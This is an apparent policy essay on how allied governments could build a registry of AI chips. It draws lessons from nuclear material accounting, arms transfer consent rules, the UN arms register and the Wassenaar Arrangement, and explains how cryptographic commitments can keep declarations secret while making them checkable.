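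Chips should be easier to count than uranium, because a server is either present or absent. Some uranium sticks to pipes and filters, so a plant's records differ slightly from its stock even when nobody has diverted any. Uranium is easier to detect, however, because it is radioactive, whereas an undeclared server looks like any other computer.

Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier IAEA system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened it because Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. A chip registry that inspectors checked only at declared data centres would have the same weakness as the earlier system.

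Nuclear accounting also covers changes that happen without moving any material. Supplier countries such as Australia and Canada attach conditions to the uranium they export, including peaceful use and the supplier's consent before it goes to another country. Accountants call these conditions obligations and record them separately from the material's owner and location. Suppose a company has 100 tonnes of uranium with Australian obligations in France and 100 equivalent tonnes without them in the United States. If the authorities agree, the company can exchange the obligations, so that the Australian conditions apply to the uranium in the United States instead, without moving either stock.

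Two allied governments, A and B, could exchange chips in much the same way that traders have exchanged uranium. A might give B the use of 10,000 H100s located in A and receive the use of 10,000 H100s located in B. The number of chips each government can use and the number in each country would stay the same, so a registry that recorded only totals would miss the exchange. In the 1980s, critics of uranium exchanges complained that traders could use them to disguise the origin of material from South Africa and Namibia. A chip registry should therefore keep the history of each entry as well as its current state.

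Nuclear material accounting is only a partial model for tracking chips. Uranium of the same grade is interchangeable, so accountants don't have to track particular atoms. Two H100s may have the same performance, but one may be in a secure military site and the other in a university, so the parties would have to track individual servers and report which ones they had exchanged.

### Consent before a buyer passes on arms

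A country that receives American defence goods needs US consent to change their ownership, possession or purpose. By law, the President may not consent to a transfer that the United States would not make itself, and must notify Congress of large transfers. Denmark and the Netherlands therefore needed US approval in 2023 to give American-made F-16 fighters to Ukraine.

This system would cover more than shipments. If it applied to chips, A would need consent to sell servers to B even if the servers stayed in the same room. It is less clear whether A would need consent to share access with B, because A would still own and possess the servers. That might depend on why A bought the chips.

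Requiring consent gives the supplier a veto as well as information. In 2022, Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine, although Germany had owned it for years. The draft AI treaty also gives its technical body a veto over each transfer. That may suit rivals who fear a secret build-up, but allies who only want to avoid surprises can require notice without consent. They could borrow another part of the arms model, in which each new owner of the goods takes on the same duty. If A had to notify C before selling servers to B, B would also have to notify C before passing them on.

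### Relying on governments' own reports

The UN Register of Conventional Arms shows what governments might disclose without inspections. Since the early 1990s, the United Nations has asked its members for annual reports on their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons, and it publishes the reports. Anyone can compare an exporter's report with the importer's, but nobody inspects the weapons. Participation peaked at more than 120 governments a year in the early 2000s and later fell by about half.

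The register's definition of a transfer is useful for chips because it includes cases where a state gains title to and control over equipment that stays in the supplier's territory, as in a sale in place. Its reporting schedule is less useful because reports for a calendar year are due by the end of the following May. If A shipped servers in March 2028, the public might not learn of it until May 2029.

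The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, which exchange confidential reports on certain exports of arms and sensitive dual-use goods. Its members designed the reports to cover exports to countries outside the group, so a transfer of chips between Britain and Japan, which are both members, would not appear in them. A British transfer of servers to Singapore, which is not a member, would be reported only if the servers were on the arrangement's list of more sensitive goods. The arrangement does show that allies are willing to exchange trade information in confidence.

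### Choosing who is told, when and by whom

Public declarations would help legislators, journalists and researchers, but rivals could also use them to learn where the chips are. If the registry is confidential, C can see individual entries, but the public depends on C to disclose any problems. Publishing only totals is a compromise, but frequent totals can reveal a transfer. If A's published total fell from 40,000 to 30,000 chips in the same quarter as B's rose from 8,000 to 18,000, readers could guess that A had transferred 10,000 chips to B. Publishing ranges once a year would hide more. Both of A's totals fall between 25,000 and 50,000, so if that were the published range, A's entry would not change.

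Advance notice of a transfer lets C watch the servers leave and arrive, but it may also reveal a military plan or tell thieves the delivery date. Reporting afterwards avoids these risks, but if reports are annual, a short loan could end before C hears of it. The draft treaty requires advance notice except in safety or security emergencies, when parties report as soon as practicable. Allies could add a deadline of perhaps seven days to keep the exception from becoming routine.

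Chipmakers, a US agency or an international non-profit could run the registry. A chipmaker's records stop at the first buyer, and each maker would have a separate list. *Report: Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* proposes giving the job to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), with more money and possibly wider powers to track ownership abroad. BIS would have the legal means to enforce the rules, but allies would report their chips to the US without necessarily learning about American ones. *OHGOOD: A Coordination Body for Compute Governance* proposes an international non-profit that would keep a register of chips and their owners.

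For three allies, a small joint office may be enough. Each government would keep its own detailed register and send the office the entries the agreement covers. The office could also hire private auditors, as Grunewald proposes for export checks. Taiwan would need special treatment, because it makes most of the chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to its nuclear facilities as a precedent, which the IAEA inspects under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

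### Fixing a declaration without revealing it

A government may be willing to declare its chips only if the details stay secret for some years. A cryptographic commitment lets it fix the declaration now and reveal it later. This usually relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

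A writes its declaration m, chooses a long random number r, and calculates

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. A gives the code c to C on 15 March and keeps m and r secret. Two years later, A reveals both. C repeats the calculation, and if the result is c, A has not changed the declaration since 15 March.

The random number prevents C from guessing how many servers A reported. Without it, if A committed to a number between 0 and 10,000, C could calculate all 10,001 possible codes in less than a second and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number, C would have far too many combinations to try.

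A can also commit to its whole registry and reveal only a few entries. It calculates a code for each of its 5,000 servers, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one code remains. This takes 13 rounds because each round roughly halves the number of codes. A gives C the final code. If C later asks to see server 2,417, A reveals that entry, its random number and at most 13 other codes, which C uses to confirm that the entry was in the original list. C could inspect 11 servers at random without seeing the other 4,989 entries.

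Another kind of commitment lets C check arithmetic on secret numbers:

commit(x, r) = gˣhʳ

Here g and h are public numbers, and the calculation uses the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. If A commits to an opening stock of 40,000 chips, a closing stock of 30,000 and a transfer of 10,000, C can check that the last two add up to the first without learning any of them. A must choose random numbers that add up in the same way and prove that none of the stocks is negative.

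A commitment shows that A has not changed its list, but A could have left 1,250 servers off the list from the start. A could also refuse to reveal the list later. The agreement therefore still needs inspections, and it should require A to open the commitment on a set date or after a specified event, such as a formal dispute.

### Objections and replies

Military secrecy is the hardest practical problem, because a defence ministry may refuse to register computers it uses for intelligence or weapons. The START I arms treaty of 1991 dealt with a similar problem by putting the locations of American and Soviet strategic weapons in a classified document. The standard IAEA agreement also lets a state remove nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor, if it reports the quantity and composition. A could similarly report that its defence ministry had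 5,000 chips without saying where, but C would again have to trust A's own auditors.

Governments may also object that an ally has no right to supervise their property. Requiring notice instead of consent partly meets this objection, as does giving every party the same duties and inspection rights, but some resistance will remain. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, and they acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical ones do.

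A registry would be valuable to thieves, hackers and an enemy choosing targets. The office could store identifiers separately from addresses, record only a region for sensitive sites, and hold cryptographic commitments instead of full entries. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and using methods that protect confidential data. These measures reduce the damage from a leak but don't remove the risk. A leak would reveal little about large commercial data centres that satellites can't already show, but it could reveal a great deal about a small military site.

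Chips made before the agreement are another difficulty. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. Three allied governments could declare their own servers from asset registers and purchase contracts, and the agreement could let them add any they had missed without penalty for the first year. Any old chips that remained undeclared would matter less as they wore out and newer ones replaced them.

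Friendly governments may see too little benefit to accept the paperwork. Scher and colleagues expect rivals to accept inspections out of fear of a catastrophe, but A and B have no comparable reason to report a sale of servers. C could give them a reason by letting only members use its supercomputers, and the United States could offer members simpler export licensing. Members would also find it easier to disprove a false rumour of a secret transfer.

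A, B and C could begin with a modest version of the agreement, registering only the servers in their public research centres, which have little to keep secret. They could add the ministries once they had used the procedure for discrepancies to settle a few real cases. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons covered only research reactors at first, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.
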